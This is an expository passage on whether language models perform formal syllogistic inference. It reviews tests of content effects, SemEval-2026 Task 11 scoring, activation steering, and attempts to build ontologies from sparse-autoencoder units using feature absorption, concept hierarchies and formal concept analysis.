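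Models trained to answer the first task with only 1 or 0, without writing the chain, memorised the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. In an earlier version of the task, a small model learned to give the right answers without writing any steps, but it did so by counting distinct letters, since every problem with the answer 0 contained one more than the problems with the answer 1. The researchers found no induction heads in this model.

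## What would show formal inference rather than surface pattern matching

A model could score high on valid arguments either by formal inference or by a shortcut, such as GPT-2 Medium's suppression of a repeated letter. To tell which it used, we need tests where the two explanations predict different answers, or different effects from intervening on the model.

### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

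If a model performs formal inference, its answer depends on the quantifiers and the positions of the terms in the way validity requires. Replacing the terms consistently should change only the words in the conclusion. Changing a quantifier or moving a term so that the argument becomes invalid should change the model's verdict from valid to invalid.

A model that matches surface patterns relies on features of the text that usually accompany the right answer, such as a conclusion that sounds true or contains words that often occur together. Its answer should change when such a feature changes, even if the logical form stays the same, and should not change when only the form does.

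Many possible mechanisms lie between formal inference and surface pattern matching. The rule "complete the conclusion with the term that isn't repeated" is abstract in one sense, because it works equally well with familiar words, invented words or letters, but it ignores the quantifiers. The atmosphere heuristic takes account of the quantifiers but ignores the positions of the terms. Each rule gives the right answer on a limited range of arguments, so a test of answers can distinguish it from inference only by including arguments on which the rule fails. A model might also combine form and content, so that a believable conclusion makes it more likely to accept an argument but doesn't determine its answer.

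### Six tests

The easiest test changes the words and keeps the form. A model that completes the robin syllogism with "animals" should complete "All wugs are blickets. All blickets are toves. Therefore, all wugs are" with "toves". Given "All robins are birds. All birds are plants", it should conclude that all robins are plants. A model that relies on the association between robins and animals would have no such association to use for wugs, and would favour "animals" over "plants" in the second argument. But a model that repeats the last word of the second premise would get all of these right. Swapping the premises would reveal this, because the model would then answer "birds".

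Keeping the words while making the form invalid is just as important. "All robins are animals. All birds are animals. Therefore, all robins are birds" has the same three terms as the original argument, and all its sentences are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model that judges by the words, or by whether the conclusion is true, would accept both arguments. Researchers should score such arguments in pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model accepts the valid argument and rejects the invalid one. If they scored each argument separately, a model that always answers "valid" would get half of them right.

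A researcher can also swap the middle term inside the model and predict the new conclusion. Consider this prompt:

> All robins are birds. All birds are toves. All fish are blickets.
> Therefore, all robins are...

Suppose a model is given "All robins are birds. All birds are toves. All fish are blickets. Therefore, all robins are". The right completion is "toves". The researcher finds the activations that carry "birds" from the first premise and replaces them with those from a prompt where that premise reads "All robins are fish". If the model uses these activations as a middle term, it should now answer "blickets". A model that takes the predicate of the second premise would still answer "toves". The nonsense words rule out an association learned from text, such as the one between fish and scales. But a model that looks up "fish" and copies the word after "fish are" would also pass. The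 researcher should therefore repeat the swap with "Some fish are blickets", since it would no longer follow that robins are blickets.

A mechanism found on Barbara should also work on other moods and figures, including negative ones. "All robins are birds. No fish are birds" implies that no robins are fish. A model that joined the outer terms using the first quantifier would conclude that all robins are fish. The model should have to supply the quantifier, since a prompt that contains "Therefore, no robins are" already gives part of the answer. Arguments with three premises are a harder test, because a model that had memorised the 24 valid forms would have to apply them twice.

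Removing components from a model can show whether they are specific to inference. Suppose that removing some attention heads stops a model from concluding that all wugs are toves. If those heads are specific to inference, the model should still be able to answer "According to the first premise, what are all wugs?" If it can't, the inference may have failed only because the damage affected the model's recall of the terms. A pattern matcher that copies words would use the same heads for both tasks, so both should fail together. Conversely, damage that makes a model forget that robins are birds should leave its performance on wugs intact if the model uses formal inference.

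Finally, the same units should be active and affect the answer when the wording or format changes. "Every robin is a bird" and "There is no robin that is not a bird" state the same premise, and a prompt can ask for a completion, a verdict or a choice among several options. A pattern matcher might use different units for each, or take the word "no" as a sign of a negative premise. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) report a mistake of this kind in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*. A language model translating arguments into logic for a solver apparently read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass".

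### Content effects in recent models

Changing the words in a syllogism hardly affects some models released in 2025. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms to judge as correct or incorrect. There were 40 originals, 40 versions with nonsense words, and the same 80 with their premises in reverse order. The table shows five of the models, with percentages averaged over several prompts and settings. "Agree" means that a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion.

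| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Same verdict with nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | 92.1 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on average when logic and belief agreed. Poddar and colleagues take this as evidence of belief bias, but in the weaker models much of the difference probably comes from how they grouped the arguments. They counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable, so most of their invalid arguments fall in the group where logic and belief agree. Given the numbers of arguments they report, a model that always answered "incorrect" would score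 78 per cent when logic and belief agree and 26 per cent when they conflict, an apparent belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored what the sentences mean.

Llama 3.2 3B comes close to this. It accepted only 16 per cent of valid arguments, and its apparent bias was 47 points. Gemma 3 27B instead accepted too many arguments, and its apparent bias was negative. The last column has the same weakness. Llama 3.2 3B was as consistent between real and nonsense words as DeepSeek V3.1, mainly because it gave nearly every argument the same answer. Changing the words is therefore a useful test only for models that also distinguish valid from invalid arguments.

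Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly all the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones, whatever words they used. This rules out believability as the main basis of its answers, and also any rule that always produces a conclusion. But the result covers only the model's answers to variations on 40 arguments, and nobody outside Google can inspect its neurons. Researchers have examined syllogism circuits only in far smaller models. Poddar and colleagues tested only models released in 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may do better still.

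### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, devoted Task 11 in 2026 to content effects. The main subtask was to judge whether English syllogisms are valid, regardless of whether they are believable. Other subtasks added irrelevant premises or extended the problem to 12 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

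The organisers divided the arguments into four groups: valid and believable (VB), valid and unbelievable (VU), invalid and believable (IB), and invalid and unbelievable (IU). If $A$ is the accuracy on a group in per cent, the content effect is the average of four differences:

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(|A_{VB} - A_{VU}| + |A_{IB} - A_{IU}| + |A_{VB} - A_{IB}| + |A_{VU} - A_{IU}|\big)$$

The ranking used a combined score, which Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) give in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* as

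$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}.$$

For example, their system had an accuracy of 93.75 per cent and a content effect of 6.25 percentage points on the multilingual version of the task. Since $\ln 7.25 \approx 1.981$, its score was $93.75/2.981 \approx 31.45$, which matches the official result. The content effect has to be in percentage points; entering it as the fraction 0.0625 would give a score of about 88.4.

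The first two differences in the formula for the content effect compare believable with unbelievable arguments, but the last two compare valid with invalid ones, so they measure a general preference for one verdict more than any effect of content. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's results, a formal solver that decided every case from a language model's translations correctly judged 50.5 per cent of the valid believable arguments and 53.9 per cent of the valid unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0 and 97.2 per cent. Believability made a difference of at most 3.4 points, yet the reported content effect was 26.3. The main problem was that translation mistakes made valid arguments look invalid.

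The score is also very sensitive to chance. A system with no errors scores 100. If it made a single error in a test of 191 arguments, its content effect would be about 1.04 and its score would fall to 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculated how large the content effect should be, on average, for a system that has the same underlying accuracy $a$ in all four groups:

$$\text{E}[\text{CE}] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

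where $N$ is the number of arguments in each group. The measured accuracies differ by chance, and taking absolute values prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling out. With 48 arguments in each group, a system that was 98 per cent accurate would have an expected content effect of about 2.3. In their analysis of the main subtask, only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show.

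This makes small improvements hard to interpret. Akinfaderin and Diallo combined the verdicts of five classifiers, each a language model with a particular prompt, and used the solver to decide when they split three to two. This reduced the average content effect from 3.39 to 2.85. But an unbiased system of similar accuracy would have had a content effect of about 3.9 on test sets of that size, so both figures are compatible with no bias. The solver overruled the majority 30 times and was right in 19 cases. In the other 11, it wrongly rejected valid arguments, including the one about glass humans.

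Some of the labels were wrong too. Kartáč and colleagues traced ten of their system's 21 apparent errors on the validation data to incorrect labels. In one case, the premises were that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal. The dataset labeled as invalid the conclusion that there are no birds that are not flightless. That conclusion follows by Barbara, so a system that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong.

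A high score in the competition is also weak evidence about neurons, because the best systems did not need a language model for the logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used text-matching rules and a language model to extract each syllogism's mood and figure, then looked them up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Their system scored a perfect 100 on the main subtask. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* also reduced arguments to a standard form before judging them, but *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* used only small language models and scored 27.80.

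Kartáč and colleagues provide the clearest comparison within one system. When they asked Qwen3 4B to judge arguments directly, it was right 84.2 per cent of the time, with a content effect of 14.7. When the same model only translated the sentences into logic and a theorem prover judged the argument, accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent and the content effect fell to 2.3. The model could therefore write out the logical form of most arguments, but it did not reliably judge them by that form.

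Giving Qwen3 4B the logical formulas instead of the English sentences did not help. It was right only 79.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had had less practice with formulas. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained small models separately on English and on several formal notations, and found that notation can matter a great deal. On one dataset, Flan-T5-large had an F1 score of 0.69 in English and 0.28 in first-order logic, although the arguments were the same. This is weak evidence about inference in general, because there were only 144 training arguments and few were ordinary syllogisms. But a model that had learned to infer from form alone should not depend so heavily on notation once it can read the notation.

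### Steering activations towards letters

If content interferes with an inference that a model could otherwise make, researchers might be able to remove the interference. Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. The simplest version adds the same vector to the residual stream for every prompt. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino et al., 2025) applied steering to content effects. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* also mentions a conditional version from 2025, based on the stored examples nearest to the input.

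Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed a different target vector for each argument. They paired each of 2,780 English syllogisms, in 24 forms, with a version that uses letters as terms. They then trained small networks called Abstractors, one for each of several middle layers. An Abstractor takes the activation vector at the last token of the English syllogism and predicts a vector like the one the model would produce for the letter version.

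To use the Abstractors, the researchers run the model twice. The first run provides the vector from which each Abstractor computes its prediction $\hat{a}$. In the second run, they mix the prediction into the activation $a_t$ at every token $t$ of the syllogism:

$$a_t' = (1 - \alpha_t)\,a_t + \alpha_t\,\hat{a}$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ rises steadily from zero at the start of the syllogism to a maximum at its end. The best maximum was usually between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last token kept about half of its original activation.

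Maraia and colleagues scored models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief bias. For example, suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time when logic and belief agree and 65 per cent when they conflict. Its average accuracy is 80 per cent and its bias is 0.30, so it scores 56. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, steering raised the average score in English from 58.1 to 97.0. Mistral 7B improved the most, from 30.2 to 96.1. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average score only to 72.0.

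The Abstractors were trained only on English words, but they also worked in other languages. In six widely used languages, including French, Russian and Chinese, the average rose from 47.8 to 85.6. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, it rose from 52.0 to 68.4. The Abstractors could hardly do this unless the models represented something relevant to validity in a similar way across languages.

These results show that the activation at the last token contains enough information to tell most valid arguments from invalid ones, even when the model's own answers are poor. They also show that the later layers produce the right answer when they receive a suitable vector. Maraia and colleagues conclude that the content effect reflects a failure of control, not a lack of ability.

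However, the Abstractors may supply part of that ability themselves. The training targets came only from letter syllogisms the model had judged correctly. When the model misjudged the letter version of an argument, the researchers substituted the most similar letter syllogism with the same form and validity. If there was none, they used one that matched only in validity. Training also moved each prediction away from a syllogism with the opposite validity. An Abstractor could therefore learn to compute whether an argument is valid and pass that on, instead of only removing the effect of the words.

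One sign that this happened is that, in English, the steered models were 1.04 to 1.17 times as accurate on arguments in words as the unsteered models were on letters. If steering had only made words look like letters, the accuracy on letters should have been roughly the limit. Maraia and colleagues attribute the excess to less noise in the representation, which is possible. They could separate the explanations by training an Abstractor on pairs without using validity, or by training it on some forms and testing it on others. They divided the data so that valid and invalid arguments were equally common in each part, but they don't report holding out any forms, so the Abstractors could have learned to recognise all 24.

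Even a successful control wouldn't show whether the unsteered model uses the abstract information. The Abstractors are extra networks that take whole activation vectors as input, and the experiments don't identify any neurons that represent terms or quantifiers.

Maraia and colleagues also tested steering on general knowledge questions and on questions in abstract algebra and formal logic. Performance fell in both groups, but less on algebra and logic, as one would expect if steering suppresses stored facts more than reasoning. This result bears on the damage test but doesn't complete it, because the two groups of questions differed in content and difficulty, and nobody checked whether the models could still recall the terms of a syllogism.

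### Causality and consistency across formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the parts of a model that represent a concept can be different from the parts that produce the answer. Researchers usually look for one set of units that does both. The study tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven relations between words, such as a thing and its category ("apple" and "fruit") or a word and its opposite ("hot" and "cold"). Each prompt contained a few example pairs and a new word to pair in the same way, in one of three formats: English with open answers, French or Spanish with open answers, or English with multiple choice.

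The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads that drive the answer. They gave the model a prompt with mismatched examples, such as "house" paired with "cold". They then replaced a head's activation with its average from prompts with correctly matched examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Representational similarity analysis identified the heads that represent the relation consistently by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if, for example, two prompts about opposites produced similar outputs even when one was in French and the other was multiple choice. The method does not measure how much a head affects the answer.

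The two rankings shared only 1, 0, 4 and 1 of their top 20 heads in the four models. The heads that drove the answer also carried information about the prompt's format. For one relation, their combined output on open prompts was nearly at right angles to their output on multiple-choice prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues then tested what each group of heads could do. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, followed by the word "salty". They added the combined output that each group had produced on prompts about opposites, and recorded which next tokens became more probable:

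| Format of the original prompts | Heads that drive the answer | Heads that are consistent across formats |
|---|---|---|
| English, open | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French, open | The beginnings of French words, up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The consistent heads thus seem to represent "opposite", while the driving heads seem to represent something closer to "give the opposite in this format". But the consistent heads could only strengthen a task that was already present, and had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

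Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The consistent heads may detect the relation and pass it to the driving heads, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku has some features that respond to mentions of capitals and others that make it name a capital. Or the consistent heads may be a backup that normally contributes little.

A search for units that are active on birds in every language and format might find one that has no effect on the robin syllogism. A search by ablation might find one that is essential to the answer but stands for "a bird, in a sentence to be completed". Neither unit would be enough to count as the concept of a bird, which the syllogism needs as its middle term. The best evidence would be that changing the first unit from "bird" to "fish" changes the second, and then the conclusion, in every format.

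Opiełka and colleagues examined attention heads and relations between words, so their result might not extend to MLP neurons or to syllogisms. Their ranking also favoured heads that distinguish all seven relations, so it could have missed a head that represents only the relation between a thing and its category.

### Which tests have models passed?

The table gives the most relevant result for each test. "Answers" means that researchers measured only what the model said.

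| Test | Result | Model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Passed: 99.2% of verdicts unchanged with nonsense words (Poddar and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers |
| New words | Partly passed: the circuit for letters matters for words too, but is not sufficient when premises are false (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium | Heads |
| Same words, invalid form | Largely passed: almost no invalid arguments accepted, though not scored in matched pairs (Poddar and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers |
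| Swapped middle term | Not tried on a syllogism; the closest result is the change from Texas to California (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features |
| Other moods and figures | Partly passed: one circuit serves four of 15 valid forms (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium | Heads |
| Damage to inference alone | Not passed: removing heads used in proofs also lowered general knowledge scores (Nguyen and colleagues) | Several, including Llama 3.1 8B | Heads |
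| Other wordings and formats | Mixed: some heads are consistent, but mostly different ones drive the answer (Opiełka and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Heads |
| Other wordings and formats | Partly passed: English Abstractors improve verdicts in nine other languages (Maraia and colleagues) | Six models, including Qwen3 14B | Whole activation vectors |

The best results are for answers from large models, but the most detailed causal evidence comes from GPT-2 Medium, which fails on many syllogism forms. None of these experiments establishes a result for individual MLP neurons. Distributed alignment search could help with the missing test of the middle term, because it can find a subspace to swap even if no single neuron represents the term.

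### Would people pass?

People also show content effects. If they can still infer formally, someone could object that the tests are too strict and that content effects shouldn't count against a model either.

The objection is right that content effects alone don't rule out formal inference. In an invented example, a person accepts 85 per cent of valid arguments and 65 per cent of invalid ones when the conclusions are believable, and 60 and 20 per cent when they are unbelievable. Believability affects this person's judgments, but so does validity. Someone who went by believability alone would accept valid and invalid arguments at the same rate when their conclusions were equally believable. So a reasonable test of either a person or a model is whether form makes a difference when believability is held constant, even if content also makes a difference.

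Psychologists disagree about how believability affects people's judgments of arguments. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias is a response bias. On that view, people are readier to answer "valid" when a conclusion is believable, but they can still distinguish valid from invalid arguments. A model could have the same problem, and Maraia and colleagues' idea of a failure of control is similar. Both accounts would need separate evidence of the underlying ability, because an abstract rule of thumb could also lead a model to accept more valid arguments.

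Comparing models with people doesn't help show that a model's neurons for robins, birds and animals work as the terms of a syllogism, though. People who accept an argument only because they believe its conclusion aren't inferring by form, so a model's resemblance to them isn't evidence that the model is. We also don't know whether people would fail the tests that involve swapping or damaging representations, because nobody can replace a person's representation of "bird" with one of "fish" and ask for the new conclusion.

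Conversely, a model could be less affected by content than people are and still reach its answers in an unfamiliar way. Poddar and colleagues wonder whether the best models are becoming formal reasoners that no longer resemble people. They note that these models' verdicts matched believability only about 52 per cent of the time, which they interpret as difficulty in judging plausibility. But they asked the models only about validity, and a perfect judge of validity would match believability in 82 of their 160 arguments, or 51 per cent. The best models did what they were asked, and their ability to judge plausibility remains untested.

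## From labelled neurons to a usable ontology

Suppose researchers have correctly labelled every unit in a language model, and the labels include "robins", "birds", "animals" and "fish". An automated reasoner given only this list still can't derive that Pip the robin is an animal, because the list names classes without stating how they are related.

### What a list of labels leaves out

An ontology needs at least six things besides the names. The table gives a query about Pip that goes wrong without each of them.

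| Missing | Query | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity conditions for classes | Pip belongs to "avian species". Is Pip a bird? | The reasoner can't tell that two labels name one class |
| Subsumption without exceptions | Is Pip an animal? | The answer is at best "probably" |
| Disjointness | Could Pip be a fish? | The reasoner can't rule it out |
| Relations other than is-a | What did Pip hatch from? | The engineer can't express the question |
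| Consistency | Is Pip a plant? | The answer is "yes", because a contradiction implies everything |
| A reasoner | Any of these | Someone has to work out the answer by hand |

Identity conditions, which specify when two units represent the same class, are hard to supply. Activity on the same inputs is not a sufficient test, because a robin unit and a bird unit would pass it on text about a garden where every bird happens to be a robin. Two units are also seldom active on exactly the same inputs, so a researcher has to allow some mismatch. One unit may then match a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third are too different to match.

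Giving two concepts separate labels doesn't make them disjoint. "Birds" and "pets" are separate labels, but some birds are pets. Ontology reasoners usually treat a claim as unknown if the ontology neither implies nor excludes it, so the engineer has to state that no bird is a fish.

The engineer could write all the missing statements by hand. The reasoner would then give good answers, but they would depend on the engineer's knowledge. For the units themselves to provide an ontology, researchers would have to infer the relations from the units' behaviour. Most attempts have dealt only with subsumption and used SAE units instead of MLP neurons.

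### Feature absorption

The obvious test of whether "robins" is a subclass of "birds" is to check that the bird unit is active whenever the robin unit is. In an SAE, this test can fail even if the model represents robins as birds, because of feature absorption. For example, a bird unit may be active on sparrows, ducks and gulls but not on robins, because the robin unit also encodes that a robin is a bird.

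SAE training encourages a unit for birds to stay inactive on text about robins. Suppose the direction for birds is (1, 0), the direction that separates robins from other birds is (0, 1), and text about a robin produces the activation (1, 1). Two units with these directions as their output vectors can reconstruct it, each with an activation of 1. A single robin unit whose output vector has length 1 and points towards (1, 1) can do the same with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the bird unit stays inactive. Some SAEs penalise the total activation, which is 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Others limit the number of active units, so using one unit instead of two leaves room for another.

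The robin unit's output vector still contains the bird direction, so the information that robins are birds is not lost. But it is missing from the inventory of units, because the bird unit does not activate on robins. Someone who labelled the bird unit from its strongest examples would have no reason to notice this.

Chanin and colleagues named the problem and devised a test for it, and Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 36 SAEs of Gemma 2 2B. The classes were again the first letters of tokens. A token counts as absorbed if a simple classifier can identify its first letter from the model's activations, none of the letter's main units is active, and another unit supplies a large part of the letter's direction. In SAEs with about 65,000 units, 20 to 40 of them active at a time, absorption affected 22 to 32 per cent of the tokens that the classifier identified correctly. In SAEs of the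 same type with at least 160 active units, it affected at most 2.4 per cent.

An absorbing unit need not stand for a subclass. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing units, and none was active mainly within the range of the unit it replaced. In one SAE, the unit for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". Another unit absorbed 306 of these, but only 56 per cent of the tokens that activated it began with "s". It responded to the letters "st" anywhere, as in "isStatic". By analogy, a unit for Christmas cards might replace the bird unit on some mentions of robins, and an engineer who assumed that absorbing units stand for subclasses would then wrongly record that all Christmas cards are birds.

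### Requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of units and tested six kinds of SAE against them. Their data were images, so the results may not carry over to text. For a parent unit such as "birds" and a child unit such as "robins", the requirements are:

1. People can understand each unit.
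2. The child is more specific than the parent.
3. The children of one parent resemble one another.
4. Whenever the child is active, the parent is active (implication).
5. When both are active, the parent is usually at least as active as the child (dominance).
6. When the parent is active, at least one of its children often is too.
7. The parent's activation rises with that of its most active child.

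The scores for implication and dominance are

$$P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(a_p \ge a_c \mid p \text{ and } c \text{ active}),$$

where $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the activations of the parent $p$ and the child $c$. Because dominance ignores the cases where the parent is silent, a pair can do well on it and badly on implication. In one set of hierarchies, parents were active on only 12 per cent of the images that activated their children, but when both were active, the parent was at least as active 94 per cent of the time.

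These requirements are weaker than those for an ontology. They don't include disjointness or consistency, and the relation they describe is broader than subsumption. Grandien and colleagues count a tennis racket as a more specific aspect of tennis, but a racket isn't a kind of tennis, and a syllogism that treated it as one would have a false premise.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 6,100 units on the activations of three models that process images (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B). For most SAEs, they then linked one unit to another as its parent if the parent was active on at least about 90 per cent of the images that activated the child, giving more weight to images where the child was more active. This weighting can link two units even if the parent is inactive on half of those images. For example, if a child is active at strength 10 on five images and at strength 1 on five others,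 and the parent is active only on the first five, the weighted share is 50/55, or 91 per cent. Because the researchers used this cut-off to choose the links, a high implication score is partly a product of how they built the hierarchy.

About a third of the units in a standard SAE trained on CLIP formed a hierarchy. Parents were generally less specific than their children, and siblings resembled one another. But the hierarchy did poorly on dominance, and the activations of parents and children rose together only weakly. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations at several levels of detail at once, generally scored better on these measures.

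Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. In the standard SAE, about 80 of 2,120 linked units were at the third level or deeper. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE trained with several limits on the number of active units, which had 1,147 of its 3,341 linked units at those levels. A syllogism needs a third level because its middle term has to be the parent of one unit and the child of another. A two-level hierarchy can contain "robins" under "birds" or "birds" under "animals", but not both premises.

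Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. For example, the bird unit might have an activation of 0.9 on a blurred robin and 0.4 on a clear one. If a researcher counted units as active only above 0.5, the clearest robins would not count as birds. Parent and child activations rose together on average in every kind of SAE, but each kind had a substantial number of parents for which the two activations moved in opposite directions.

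Some of the hierarchies make sense to people but would mislead a reasoner. The Matryoshka SAE with the deep hierarchy grouped many kinds of bird under one unit and put roosters and hens under chickens. It also put eggs under chickens and angels under birds, probably because angels have wings and feathers. Another unit had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables as its children. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and the word "pool" connects all three. A reasoner that took these links as subsumption would conclude that angels are birds and that billiard tables and ponds belong to one class. This is the same mistake as treating the two meanings of "banks" as one middle term.

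### Enforcing the hierarchy

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents an SAE in which each high-level unit has its own small set of low-level units. The SAE computes a low-level unit only when its parent is active, so an active low-level unit always has an active parent. It also keeps at most one low-level unit per parent, so siblings are never active together. The design thus guarantees two of the missing items, subsumption and disjointness, at the level of activations.

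This doesn't make the statements true of the classes in the labels. In one of the researchers' examples, from an SAE of Gemma 2 2B, a high-level unit for marriage has low-level units for divorce, engagement and marriage, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. The text that activates these low-level units includes a mention of a place called Bridal Falls, so the high-level unit must have been active there too. Enforced disjointness can also be wrong. If "songbirds" and "young birds" were siblings, a young songbird could activate only one of them.

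Muchane and colleagues report that their design improves reconstruction and keeps the units at least as interpretable. But when Grandien and colleagues trained this kind of SAE on images, its children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

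### Approximate inclusions do not chain

Barbara works because inclusion is transitive, but inclusion in 90 per cent of cases is not transitive. Suppose 9 of A's 10 members are in B, and 90 of B's 100 members are in C. The 9 members that A shares with B could all be among the 10 members of B that are outside C. If A's remaining member is also outside C, then A and C have no members in common, even though each inclusion holds in 90 per cent of cases.

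In general, if a share $\varepsilon_1$ of A lies outside B and a share $\varepsilon_2$ of B lies outside C, then

$$P(C \mid A) \ge 1 - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2\,\frac{|B|}{|A|}.$$

When A and B are the same size and both shares are 0.1, at least 80 per cent of A is in C. When B is ten times as large as A, the formula guarantees nothing, and $\varepsilon_2$ would have to be at most 0.01 to restore the 80 per cent. This is a problem for hierarchies, because a class is usually much larger than its subclasses.

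The chain would usually hold fairly well if A were a random sample of B, but exceptions tend to cluster in subclasses. Most birds fly, for example, but no penguins do. Absorption can cluster a unit's exceptions in the same way. Suppose the animal unit is inactive on robins because a robin unit activates in its place, and robins make up a tenth of the inputs that activate the bird unit. The bird unit is active on every robin, and the animal unit is active on 90 per cent of birds, yet the animal unit is never active on a robin.

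This is a problem for any hierarchy built from conditional activation frequencies. Grandien and colleagues simplify their graphs, which makes the problem harder to notice. If "animals" is the parent of "birds" and "birds" is the parent of "robins", they delete any direct link from "animals" to "robins" as redundant. That link would be redundant in an exact hierarchy, but in an approximate one the simplified graph looks the same whether or not the link passed the 90 per cent test. Their implication score averages over only the remaining links, so a direct link that failed the test doesn't lower it. Anyone using such a graph for syllogisms would have to check every conclusion against the activations, which would make the syllogism unnecessary.

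### Formal concept analysis

Chains are safe if every inclusion is exact. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method set out in a textbook by Bernhard Ganter and Rudolf Wille, builds a hierarchy of exact inclusions from any table of objects and their attributes. Here the objects are three words, the attributes are three units, and a cross means that the unit is active on the word:

| | Animal unit | Bird unit | Swimmer unit |
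|---|---|---|---|
| robin | × | × | |
| penguin | × | × | × |
| trout | × | | × |

For a set of words $A$, let $f(A)$ be the set of units active on all of them. For a set of units $M$, let $g(M)$ be the set of words that activate all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, M)$ in which $f(A) = M$ and $g(M) = A$, so that neither set can grow without the other shrinking. The table has four:

- robin, penguin and trout, with the animal unit;
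- robin and penguin, with the animal and bird units;
- penguin and trout, with the animal and swimmer units;
- penguin, with all three units.

One formal concept is below another if its words are a subset of the other's, which also means its units include the other's. The meet of two formal concepts contains the words they share, so the meet of the second and third is the fourth. Their join is the smallest formal concept above both, which is the first. An ordering in which every two elements have a meet and a join is called a lattice.

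Applying $f$ and then $g$ to a set of words gives its closure, the smallest set containing those words that the units can pick out. The closure of "robin" is "robin" and "penguin", since both words activate the animal and bird units and no unit is active on robins alone. So these three units can't express the class of robins. Closure tests whether the existing units can pick out a class, while the separation theorem concerns whether a suitable unit could exist.

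The inclusions in the lattice are exact, so they chain, but they hold only for the words in the table. One missing cross can also break an inclusion. If absorption removed the animal unit's cross on "robin", the bird unit would no longer be below the animal unit. The animal and swimmer units would then be active on the same two words, and the method would treat them as one class.

### A lattice of units from Gemma

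Zhang and colleagues applied formal concept analysis to the 36 SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, with tokens as the objects. Exact closure was useless for human classes because hardly any unit is active on every member. So, as before, a unit counted as covering a class if it was active on at least 70 per cent of its members. But units that each cover a class may not cover it in combination. If three units each miss a different fifth of the class, only two fifths of its members activate all three. In most cases, the combination of all the units covering a letter no longer covered that letter, so the researchers used the most selective single unit for each class.

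They then took 58,104 cases in which one human-defined class contains another, such as tokens that begin with "s" and tokens that begin with "st". The unit for the narrower class lay strictly within the unit for the broader one in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Both classes had the same unit in 39 per cent, and neither unit contained the other in 29 per cent. Most of the classes concerned spelling, but classes based on meaning did only somewhat better. For pairs such as weekdays within words about time, the units were properly nested in 12 per cent of cases and not nested at all in 60 per cent. When the researchers replaced the narrower class with a random part of the broader one, the share not nested at all fell to 13 per cent, so the method did not cause most of the failures.

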